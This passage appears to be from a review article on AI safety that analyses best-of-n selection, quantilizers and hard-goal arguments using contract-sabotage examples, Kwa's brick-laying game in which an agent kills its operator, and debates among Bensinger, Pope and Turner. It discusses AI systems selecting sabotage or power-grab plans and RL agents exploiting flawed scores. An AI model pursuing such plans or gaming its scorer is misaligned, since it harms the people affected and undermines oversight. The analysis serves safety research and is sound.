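In their simulated example, 39% of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe outputs that pass have a much lower true value than the safe ones, but the scorer's errors on them are five times as large. The share of choices that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the choice among passing outputs was random, that share stayed near the original rate, so the scorer caused the increase.

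The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and used a separate classifier to decide which answers were really unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

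The two runs used the same answers and the same filter, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed. At n = 256, the system had only unsafe answers to choose from in 1.6% of cases with either reward model. An unsafe answer outscored an available safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The exact rates are uncertain because the classifier that defined "unsafe" also makes mistakes, but the comparison shows that more samples can make a filtered system safer or less safe, depending on the reward model.

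The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, clips the scores to a fixed range and applies Huang and colleagues' weighting to the outputs that pass the filter. For any n, this limits how far the scorer can favour the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove them. The remedy can be worse than ordinary selection when the scorer ranks safe outputs well. With Skywork, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n. The analysis assumes independent samples, so it doesn't cover methods that use scores to guide further sampling.

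In the contract example, sabotage plans make up 0.1% of the reference distribution. Suppose a filter catches 99% of them, and the rest outscore every other plan that passes. The chance that best-of-1,000 picks sabotage drops from 63% to about 1%. With 100,000 samples it returns to 63%, because drawing 100 times as many plans offsets the filter. The filter may also be most likely to miss sabotage plans described in harmless terms, and a scorer that judges the same text could rate those plans highly.

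### Unscored harm and plans that only read well

A scorer that leaves out harm, like the firm's in the contract example, will overrate extreme plans even if it predicts their success perfectly, because it favours every plan that succeeds by causing harm. Averaging several scorers that leave out the same harm wouldn't correct this error.

A scorer can also overrate a grand plan that would fail. Ambitious plans are probably harder to judge than routine ones, so their scores may contain larger errors. Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the number of samples at which bad plans with more variable scores start to beat good plans with a higher average:

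n ≈ exp((difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²))

If sound plans score 10 points higher on average than unsound ones, and the standard deviations are 10 for sound plans and 12 for unsound ones, the crossover comes at about 270,000 samples. If the standard deviation for unsound plans is 15 instead, it comes at about seven. The crossover therefore depends heavily on the size of the scorer's errors, though the formula becomes less accurate when unsound plans are very rare.

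A scorer that can be fooled by convincing writing may change two terms of the product p × A × w. It may raise A, the factor by which selection amplifies extreme plans, and lower w, the share of selected extreme plans that would work. Predicting success more accurately reduces this problem but also helps the scorer find extreme plans that would work. If the score still omits harm, the improvement could make a successful power grab more likely.

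Random errors can even make a scorer less likely to pick an extreme plan. Suppose a scorer ignores harm, and a batch contains 999 ordinary plans whose correct score is 50 and one sabotage plan whose correct score is 90. Without errors, the scorer always picks the sabotage plan. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, it picks that plan about three-quarters of the time, and with a standard deviation of 20, only about one time in eight. With so many ordinary plans, a few can be overrated by enough to outscore the sabotage plan.

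## Quantilizers and the limit on expected harm

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of plans instead of taking the single best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. Best-of-n picks a top-ranked sabotage plan whenever it draws one, but a quantilizer that uses the top 1% of plans picks sabotage only as often as it occurs within that 1%. The rule's main advantage is that it limits expected harm even if nobody can define the harm in advance.

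MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, presents the rule as a precise form of satisficing, or accepting a plan that is good enough rather than looking for the best. A plain satisficer might accept any plan above its threshold, including a power grab. The quantilizer samples from the good plans in proportion to their probability in the reference distribution, so a power grab stays unlikely if people rarely propose one.

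### Definition and proof

To build a q-quantilizer, rank the plans by score and collect them from the top down until their total probability in the reference distribution reaches q. The quantilizer picks one of the collected plans at random, in proportion to its reference probability. These probabilities add up to q, so dividing by q makes them add up to 1:

P(plan after quantilizing) = P(plan in the reference distribution) / q

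Plans outside the top fraction are never chosen, and a plan that straddles the boundary gets only the remaining probability. The amplification factor therefore never exceeds 1/q. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the same as a single draw. As q approaches zero, it comes close to always choosing the highest-scoring plan.

Now let the cost of a plan be any measure of harm that is never negative. The expected cost of the quantilizer's choice is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times its cost. Each probability is at most 1/q times the plan's reference probability, so each term is at most 1/q times the matching term for a single draw. Adding up the terms gives Taylor's result:

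expected cost after quantilizing ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a single draw

A 0.1-quantilizer can have at most 10 times the expected harm of a single draw, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that harm is never negative, so the limit applies equally to lost money, deaths and harms that nobody has thought of. It also holds regardless of the scorer's accuracy.

Let a plan's harm be 1 if it causes a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The expected harm is then the probability of a catastrophe. If that probability is 10⁻⁹ for a single draw from the human-like distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 raises it to at most 10⁻⁶. Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 for the single draw and at most 8,000 for the quantilizer.

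### Why no rule with the same guarantee scores higher

Suppose another rule also keeps expected harm within 1/q times that of a single draw, no matter how much harm each plan does. If one plan does 1 unit of harm and the others do none, the expected harm equals the probability of picking that plan. The rule therefore can't pick it with more than 1/q times its reference probability. This limit holds for every plan, because any plan could be the harmful one.

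The expected score under these caps is highest when the best plan gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. These plans have a total reference probability of q, so the result is a q-quantilizer. Any rule that gives probability to a plan outside this group leaves room under the cap of a better plan, and moving the probability to that better plan would increase the expected score.

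In the contract example, suppose that all plans of the same kind have the same estimated chance of winning. With q = 0.05, each kind can become at most 20 times as likely:

| Kind of plan | Estimated chance of winning | Reference probability | Cap | Chance that the quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Early meeting with engineers | 54% | 1.9% | 38% | 38% |
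| Faster delivery | 52% | 18% | none | 60% |
| Lower price | 50% | 80% | none | 0% |

The firm's average estimated chance of winning rises from 50.5% for a single draw to 53.5%. Always choosing sabotage would raise it to 90%, so the firm gives up most of the possible gain from selection to keep the guarantee, although much of that gain would have come from committing a crime.

The cap on expected harm depends on choosing at random. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) points out that other methods combine imitation with optimisation by maximising a weighted sum of the two. If such a method always picks the same text, it can far exceed the cap. A text with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ would become 10³⁰ times as likely, so a harm that only that text causes could be negligibly likely under the reference distribution but certain after selection.

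### When the limit is uninformative

If a single draw from the human-like distribution causes a catastrophe with probability p, a q-quantilizer causes one with probability at most p/q. This limit is uninformative when p is at least q, because no probability can exceed 1.

| Probability of catastrophe in a single draw | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.001 | Limit at q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
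| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | none |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | none | none |

The worst case can happen. If the scorer in the contract example ranks sabotage first, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks it every time, while best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time.

The limit covers a single decision, and repeated quantilizing can multiply it. It also applies only to the distribution the system actually samples from, which post-training may have shifted. And p refers to a random plan carried out by the same system. A plan that does little harm when a person tries it might do far more when a faster AI agent with more access carries it out.

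Random choice gives little protection if the reference distribution isn't human-like. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, with a base distribution that weights every available option equally. If many of the options involve gaining power, many of the top-scoring ones may too. A distribution of human proposals helps only because people rarely propose power grabs.

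MIRI's reply to a related objection has the same weakness. The objection is that a satisficer might hand its task to an unrestricted maximiser, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is very rare in the reference distribution. That answer was probably stronger in 2015, because people now routinely propose giving work to AI systems.

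*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a guarantee for developers who have several models and believe some are safe but don't know which. In each round, the system draws an output from a randomly chosen model and looks up the probability that each of the k models gives it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer.

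The chance of accepting a harmful output in any one round is at most the average chance that the s safest models would produce one, and over R rounds it is at most R times that average. Suppose one of three models proposes a catastrophic plan 1% of the time, and the other two do so once in a billion times. With s = 2 and R = 10, the chance of accepting a catastrophic plan is at most 10⁻⁸. The method doesn't rank outputs by quality, so it could provide a safer reference distribution but not better plans. It would also help little if all the models had learned the same dangerous plan from the same human text.

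### Comparison with best-of-n

Best-of-n can make any plan at most n times as likely, so Taylor's proof gives it a limit on expected cost too, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both have a worst-case factor of 100. They differ in which plans reach it:

| Score quantile of a rare plan | Amplification factor, q = 0.01 | Amplification factor, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
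| 98th percentile | 0 | 13.5 |
| Just above the 99th percentile | 100 | 37 |
| 99.5th percentile | 100 | 61 |
| Very top | 100 | 100 |

The quantilizer's choice falls evenly across the top 1%, so its average score quantile is 0.995. For best-of-100, the average is 100/101, or about 0.990, because some of its choices come from below the top 1%. Best-of-n would need 199 samples to match the quantilizer's average, and its worst-case factor would then be 199. More generally, the optimality proof implies that best-of-n can't have a higher expected score than a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because both obey the same caps.

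Best-of-n looks better if one measures the shift by KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues use the fact that this divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the largest amplification factor. A quantilizer reaches that limit because it amplifies every plan it can choose by the same factor, except possibly a plan on the boundary. At q = 0.01 its divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, compared with about 3.6 for best-of-100. A quantilizer with a divergence of 3.6 nats would have an average quantile of about 0.987, slightly below the 0.990 of best-of-100. Which rule is more efficient therefore depends on whether one wants to limit the average shift or the largest one, and the largest matters more for rare catastrophic plans.

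LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page on a forum about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. With a language model, though, a close approximation is easy to build. The system can draw 1,000 plans and pick one at random from the best 10. A plan with probability p appears 1,000 × p times on average, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so selection can multiply the plan's probability by at most 100. This bound holds exactly, even with a finite batch or correlated samples. The average score quantile of the chosen plan is 0.9945, almost the same as for a true quantilizer. This takes ten times as many samples as best-of-100.

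In a 2023 LessWrong post, Alex_Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. Sampling from the 90th to the 99th percentile would exclude the highest-scoring plans, where the scorer may make its worst mistakes. The worst-case factor would be 1/0.09, or about 11, instead of 10 for the top 10%, and the average score would be slightly lower. The change is a small loss by Taylor's standard, because that standard involves no assumption about where the harm lies. A developer with good reason to expect extreme plans at the very top might still prefer this cutoff, though it would also discard the best harmless plans.

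### Hidden gains, hidden losses and the choice of q

Carey examined when quantilizing gives the best guarantee on true value, rather than only on harm. A plan's true value is its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. The reference distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the analysis assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k in them. This assumption reflects the idea that good teachers may leave something out of their instructions only if they demonstrate it properly.

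If the hidden part is never positive, so that the score can only overestimate, a quantilizer's true value is on average at least

average score after quantilizing − k/q

If the developer chooses q well, no other rule has a better worst case. A smaller q raises the average score but also increases the possible loss. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the hidden cost of a single draw averages k = 0.01. A single draw then has an average true value of 0.49. At q = 0.14 the guaranteed average true value is about 0.86, but at q = 0.01 it falls just below zero, because the possible loss is as large as the whole range of scores. The best q in this example is √(2k), so a developer who trusts the scorer more, and therefore assumes a smaller k, can use a smaller q.

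*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that pursue an imperfect objective. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent that fully maximises such an objective will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information. It also argues that if the objective contains a modest amount of information, a sufficiently constrained agent can still improve on present performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The law supports moderate selection in general, but a developer would still have to work out how much selection is moderate for a given task.

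Carey's guarantee gets much weaker if plans can also have hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and 1% have a hidden harm of 99. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. If the harmful plans happen to score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those and causes a harm of 99 every time. Larger hidden benefits can offset larger harms in the average.

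Carey proved that the best rule depends on which of these hidden effects have a limit:

| Hidden gains | Hidden losses | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Unlimited | Quantilizing |
| Unlimited | Limited | Either imitation or full optimisation |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitation |

With limited losses, a full optimiser can't lose more than a known amount, so it may as well choose the plan with the highest score, though imitation may still be better if that amount is large. When gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation avoids the risk of an arbitrarily bad result. Any departure from the reference distribution makes some plan more likely and another less likely. A large enough hidden loss on the first and gain on the second can then make the result as bad as possible without limit, while leaving the average in the demonstrations unchanged.

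Taylor raised a similar problem about ordinary actions. Small choices can have large and unpredictable effects later, so most everyday plans may turn out either very good or very bad. People's choices would still do no net harm on average, because the good effects offset the bad ones, but the limit on expected harm includes only the bad effects. If every plan has an equal chance of a hidden gain or loss of 1,000 points, the expected harm of a single draw is 500. At q = 0.01 the limit is 50,000, or 50 times the largest possible loss.

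A quantilizer wouldn't necessarily do badly in such a world. If scores are unrelated to the hidden effects, selection leaves the average hidden effect at zero. Selection becomes dangerous when something that raises the score also tends to cause the losses. This probably isn't true of side effects of the weather or of chance meetings, but it might be true of a power grab, because control over other people can both cause the harm and raise the plan's score.

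Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In Mountain Car, the goal was to drive a car out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded being further to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the goal was to get a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the score was the ordinary game score. Carey trained imitators on human demonstrations and quantilizers on only the highest-scoring demonstrations, then compared both with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the score.

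The reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the real goal. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball. The trained systems only approximated a true quantilizer, and a small q left little data, about 38 of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations at q = 0.01. The experiments therefore support avoiding full optimisation more strongly than they support choosing quantilizers over imitation.

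### Whether power and danger rise together

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing adds little to the model it samples from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A single plan drawn from a human-like distribution is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Lowering q can make both more likely. Jermyn also worries about what a model imitates in its rarest outputs. When asked for a biologist's work, it might write as a better biologist than any alive, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

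According to one reply on the same page, quantilizers were meant to be safer than non-generative systems, such as an optimiser that searches all possible plans without regard to what people would propose. The reply adds the conditions that the training distribution has to be safe and the task has to be achievable without much filtering. If the highest-scoring plan is catastrophic, an unconstrained optimiser that finds it will choose it every time. If a single draw has probability p = 10⁻⁹ of being catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would choose a catastrophic plan at most one time in a million, which could still be a thousand times the risk of a single draw.

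The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. A developer faces Jermyn's trade-off when deciding how many samples to draw from an existing human-like model, but has more reason to follow the reply when choosing between such a model and a system that optimises freely.

The trade-off also depends on the task. Suppose a fraction s of the reference distribution would solve the problem, and the scorer ranks those plans first. With q = s, the quantilizer always picks a solution, and the chance of a catastrophe is at most p/s. If one plan in 1,000 is a solution and one in a billion is catastrophic, that chance is at most one in a million. If solutions are as rare as catastrophic plans, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. Harder goals can raise this ratio, and Thomas Kwa has explored this possibility with a toy game.

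Jermyn's second objection is that quantilizing is inefficient. It takes about 1/q samples to add only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, and Jermyn expects that training a larger model for longer would usually be a better use of the computing power. If so, competition could lead developers to devote little computing power to selection and more to training, and the risk would then depend mainly on the trained model's own distribution.

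A commenter on Jermyn's essay said that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, Taylor's inequality requires only a finite average cost, but a very large cost can dominate that average even if it is too rare to notice. A cost of 10¹⁵ units with a probability of 10⁻¹² adds 1,000 units to the expected cost of a single draw, yet a trillion ordinary samples would contain only about one such case.

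MIRI mentions a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which would limit a system's impact only within a chosen domain. The hope is to gain more benefit without a proportional increase in harm. Jermyn couldn't see how this differed from ordinary quantilization, because both seemed to lead to the same procedure.

### The argument from limited output

In a 2021 post on LessWrong, itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can send only a short message, about log₂(1/q) bits long. For q = 0.001, that is about ten bits. MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had not been satisfied with the idea. itaibn0 concluded that if quantilizing amounts to the same thing, it also fails as a way to control an AI.

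An n-bit message can specify about 2ⁿ different strategies. If the reference distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best of these has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q set to that probability picks only strategies that score at least as well as that one, so it does no worse than the optimiser.

The other half uses a numbered list of strategies drawn from the reference distribution by a random number generator with public settings. About one in every 2ⁿ entries is in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so one should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The optimiser can identify it with a message of about n bits, and so does at least as well as the worst strategy the quantilizer might choose. A few more bits would let it find a strategy better than most of those the quantilizer might choose. The two systems therefore have similar scores,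 give or take a small fixed number of bits.

Similar scores don't imply similar harm, however. Suppose someone draws 1,000 plans from a human-like distribution, numbers them, and lets a perfect optimiser choose one by sending back its number. The number takes about ten bits, and the procedure is best-of-1,000 with the optimiser as the scorer. Even an optimiser designed to cause a catastrophe could therefore raise the probability of one from 10⁻⁹ to at most 10⁻⁶. The equivalence supports Taylor's limit in this case.

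The result would be different if the ten bits were used to select from a list of short computer programs. A dangerous program might be common on that list, and a quantilizer over the list would then also be dangerous. Replies to itaibn0 therefore focused on the reference distribution. One gave the example of a robot that makes coffee. If the distribution consists of random movements, nearly all of them leave the robot twitching on the floor, and only an extremely small q produces any coffee. If people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer over their attempts with q = 0.25 would do better than they do. It would be equivalent to an imitator of people plus an optimiser that sends two bits.

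itaibn0's argument does establish a limit on usefulness. At q = 0.001, a quantilizer adds about ten bits of information to what is already in the reference distribution, and everything else in a good plan has to come from the human-like proposals. These bits can add up over many decisions, so the ten-bit limit is reassuring only if the system makes few of them.

### Prompts as a form of selection

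These limits are all relative to the distribution that follows a given prompt. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey suggested viewing a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the likelihood that a person would write that prompt. That likelihood is very low for most prompts, so any guarantee relative to human writing as a whole is very weak.

The mathematics is the same as for a test that texts pass or fail. Among all the texts that people might write, the prompt keeps those that begin in a certain way and discards the rest:

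P(plan given the prompt) = P(prompt followed by the plan) / P(prompt) ≤ P(plan) / P(prompt)

A prompt with a probability of 10⁻¹² can therefore make a plan up to 10¹² times as likely as it is in human writing generally, and a prompt of a few dozen tokens can easily be rarer than that. If one text in 10¹⁵ contains a catastrophic plan, the upper limit on the probability of such a plan after the prompt is one in 1,000. Quantilizing with q = 0.001 then raises the limit to 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

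The worst case would require every catastrophic plan in human writing to follow that exact prompt. But most of the details that make a prompt improbable are unrelated to harm. Adding a 12-digit order number to a request for a pricing plan makes the prompt about a trillion times rarer but should have almost no effect on how often the answer involves sabotage. A request to win "at any cost" is much more common, yet probably raises the odds of sabotage far more. Carey's remark shows that a developer can't rely on extreme plans being rare in human writing as a whole, and has to base the value of p on the prompts the system will actually receive.

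## Hard goals and the share of successful plans that are extreme

Extreme plans can be very rare among all proposals and still make up most of the successful ones. This happens if a goal is so hard that ordinary plans almost never achieve it, while seizing power makes success much more likely. A system that keeps sampling until something works would then usually end up with an extreme plan.

### Bayes' rule for successful plans

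Let p be the probability of extreme plans in the reference distribution, r the fraction of them that achieve the goal, and s the total probability of ordinary plans that achieve it. Bayes' rule gives the share of successful plans that are extreme:

share = p·r / (p·r + s)

Suppose extreme plans have a probability of one in a billion and succeed half the time. The share then depends on how often ordinary plans succeed:

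| Probability of an ordinary plan that succeeds (s) | Share of successful plans that are extreme |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5 in 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 33% |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.8% |

The table makes the strong assumption that r is one half in every row. Extreme plans may also fail at goals that ordinary plans rarely achieve. If r fell a billionfold from the first row to the last, as s does, the share would stay at 5 in 10 million. A hard goal therefore raises the share of successful plans that are extreme only to the extent that power over others helps to achieve it.

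Power probably helps little with a mathematical proof. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention in *CheatBench* that AI has settled famous mathematical questions, such as whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. People had failed to reach these goals for decades, but a system could reach them by writing down an argument. More capable models also raise s, so a goal that is nearly impossible for one model's ordinary plans may be routine for the next model's.

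The share matters most for a system that keeps drawing until it finds a successful plan. For the hard goal in the last row of the table, this takes about two billion draws on average. If a system draws only 1,000 plans and picks at random among those that pass a perfect test of success, it picks a successful extreme plan about 5 times in 10 million for the hard goal and 3 times in 10 million for the easy goal in the first row. With a million draws, the risk is 5 in 10,000 for the hard goal and 5 in 10 million for the easy one. Limiting the number of draws keeps the risk low for the hard goal, but the system will nearly always fail to find a successful plan.

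Real tests also make mistakes, and these matter more as success becomes rarer. If a test wrongly passes one failing plan in a million, then in the last row it passes about 2,000 failing plans, extreme or not, for every successful one.

### Kwa's brick-laying game

Thomas Kwa's toy game from 2024 shows how the share can grow with the length of a task. An agent has to place N bricks in a row, one per step, with a human operator present. At each step it takes one of four actions at random, regardless of what it did before:

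| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Place a normal brick | 1/4 |
| Place a wobbly brick | 1/4 |
| Do nothing | 1/2 − p |
| Kill the operator and place a normal brick | p |

Safety training has reduced the probability of the forbidden action to p = 10⁻²⁰. Capability training then guarantees that the agent finishes the tower. Kwa models this by conditioning on success, which means discarding every action sequence that fails and keeping the rest in proportion to their original probabilities.

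In one version, both types of brick are acceptable. The agent places a brick with probability 1/2 + p at each step, and does so without the forbidden action with probability 1/2. Multiplying over N steps gives

P(no killing | success) = (1/2)^N / (1/2 + p)^N = 1/(1 + 2p)^N

This stays above one half until N reaches about ln 2/(2p), or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps. The forbidden action is only one more way to place a single brick, so its rarity protects the operator for a very long time.

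In the other version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if the agent places a wobbly brick. An agent that never kills has to place N normal bricks, which has a probability of (1/4)^N. If it first kills at step k, the steps before that still need normal bricks, but either type will do afterwards. The probability of succeeding in this way is

(1/4)^(k−1) × p × (1/2 + p)^(N−k)

Adding this up for every k from 1 to N gives the total probability of success with a killing. Dividing by (1/4)^N then gives the odds of killing against not killing, among successful sequences:

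odds = (4p/(1 + 4p)) × ((2 + 4p)^N − 1) ≈ 4p × 2^N

The chance that a successful sequence contains no killing is 1/(1 + odds). Each additional brick doubles the odds, so the danger appears quite suddenly:

| Bricks (N) | Chance that a successful sequence includes a killing |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

About half of these killings happen at the first step, because an early killing makes more of the later steps easier. To keep the risk below 50% for a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce p to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰², which is hardly realistic.

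### What drives the result

The doubling comes from assuming that the forbidden action makes every later step twice as likely to succeed. Kwa reports similar results for several variants, including one in which the agent can kill only on the first turn and one in which it has to solve a maze with a shortcut that involves killing. The size of the benefit per step strongly affects how long a plan must be before killing becomes more likely than not. If the operator knocks the tower over after only one wobbly brick in ten, that point comes at about 830 steps instead of 65. If the operator always reacts, but the agent places wobbly bricks 1% of the time and normal ones 49%, it comes at about 2,050 steps. A competent agent would probably learn to avoid wobbly bricks, which can postpone the problem.

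The game also assumes that the agent always succeeds. Without that assumption, the chance of building a 65-brick tower in the clumsy version is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. Picking the best of a million samples would almost never produce one, and the chance of picking a sequence that includes a killing is at most 65 × 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁶, or less than one in a trillion. The 60% figure applies only to systems that succeed some other way, such as through training or selection after every step, and only if those methods preserve the relative probabilities of successful sequences.

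Nobody stops the agent in Kwa's game, and each step gives it another chance to kill. If p were exactly zero, as in a model that reliably refused, the agent would never kill, however long the tower. The game therefore supports the conclusion that making a harmful action rare is weak protection on long tasks if the action keeps making success easier and the system selects very strongly for success.

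### Bensinger's argument about ambitious goals

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, argued that most plans that achieve a sufficiently ambitious goal would be lethal. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans one could write in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

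The reasoning is that such a goal usually requires knowledge and technology powerful enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and eliminates threats. People use resources that could go toward the plan, and they might build a rival AI. According to Bensinger, the danger lies in the sequence of actions itself, so it remains even if an AI only recommends the plan and people carry it out.

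This thought experiment covers every plan that could be written down, not just those people would propose. Bensinger therefore also claims that current machine learning is on course to produce systems more like random samplers of plans than like extremely capable people. Human plans reflect values and ways of thinking that depend on complicated machinery in the brain. A system can learn to predict people without having that machinery, just as it can model clouds well without being a cloud. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor human ones are a good approximation for machine learning systems.

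In terms of Bayes' rule, the first claim is that r is much larger than the success rate of ordinary plans, and the second is that p is not very small. A human-like distribution can weaken the argument without refuting it. If training on human text makes extreme plans a thousand times rarer, they make up most of the successful plans only when ordinary plans also succeed a thousand times less often.

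One commenter doubted that lethal plans would dominate even in Bensinger's thought experiment. A complete plan for taking over the world might be longer than one that simply achieves the goal, and the weighting gives longer plans less weight. If each extra bit halves a plan's probability, 100 extra bits make it about 10³⁰ times less likely. Takeover plans could still dominate if they had enough variants or if the shorter plans almost never worked, but Bensinger's essay doesn't establish either.

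The same commenter suggested that an AI might search through plans and take the first one that seems good enough. This helps if "good enough" means something easier than the full goal, or if the system gives up after a set number of tries. It doesn't help if only full success counts, because stopping at the first success gives a random draw from the successful plans, which is what Bayes' rule describes.

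Another suggestion was to ask an AI how a person would achieve the goal, and then follow its prediction. That would keep p low, since people rarely propose to seize power, but it would also keep s low for a goal that no person knows how to achieve. Bensinger's essay adds that a predictor able to reach such goals would probably be an alien optimisation process that happens to be good at imitation.

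### The dispute over the prior

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that one can describe any training process as random sampling from some distribution, or prior, and that the conclusion that AI will be lethal depends on which prior it is and how it differs from the one behind human learning. Pope saw no reason to think that a prior based on the length of a plan in a formal language describes what neural networks learn, and cited a paper suggesting that training instead favours solutions in large clusters of similar networks.

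Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that this was still random sampling, only with a different bias. The commenter dxu asked why it wasn't enough that the AI's prior differs from ours, since an arbitrary prior is unlikely to produce the plans we would. Pope answered that people's learning biases also differ, without making them hopelessly opposed to one another, and that training on human data makes a network's biases at least somewhat human.

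Kokotajlo thought the gap between people and neural networks was much larger than the gap between any two people. The properties of human plans come from biology and culture, and Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects training on human text to reproduce enough of them. Another participant considered language models "extremely human, not alien at all" because they learn from the products of human thought. But this participant didn't conclude that the models were safe, because agents with identical knowledge of the world can have different goals, and humans often fight each other.

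Pope has a strong objection to drawing conclusions from the space of all writable plans. For a base model, the relevant prior is the distribution of texts it generates, and most of those texts resemble human writing. But most of them would also fail to achieve a very hard goal. The few plans that succeed come from the tail of the distribution, where resemblance to human writing is least certain. Kokotajlo's concern therefore remains important for hard goals even if Pope is right about typical plans.

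*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* avoids the question of which plans are common. In its model, random behaviour is safe, since an untrained robot with random controls would simply fall over, and the danger comes from capable agents with flawed objectives. The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D/a

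Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these averages. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all outcomes.

This minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose true values have a maximum of 1, we require an average of 0.5, and maximising an irrelevant objective gives about 0.01. If a is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. According to the paper, the real figure is probably prohibitive, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes,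 but none between groups.

### How a system chooses among successful plans

Alex Turner, whose earlier theorems are a leading formal argument for power-seeking, disputes the claim that the danger lies in the plans themselves. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (January 2026), Turner distinguishes two ideas. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power helps with most goals, and success-conditioned convergence is the idea that most plans that achieve a particular hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger's argument concerns the second. Turner argues that both ideas require assumptions about how an AI selects plans, which Turner calls the AI's psychology.

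Turner represents the selection process as a function that takes the set of possible plans and returns one. A pure success maximiser returns the plan with the highest chance of success:

f(Plans) = the plan in Plans with the highest P(success)

Another function could choose the most promising plan among the safe ones. The alignment tax is how much lower that plan's chance of success is than the best extreme plan's. If the best extreme plan works 90% of the time and the best safe plan 60%, the tax is 30 percentage points. The world determines the size of the tax, and the AI's psychology determines whether it chooses the safe plan anyway. The danger lies entirely in the task only when no safe plan can succeed.

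In the hardest row of the Bayes table, a system that samples plans needs about two billion draws on average to find any success, and a trillion to find an ordinary one. A developer who discards extreme plans therefore needs about 500 times as many draws for each success. Bensinger's random sampler never makes these extra draws, and Turner argues that this is an assumption about the sampler.

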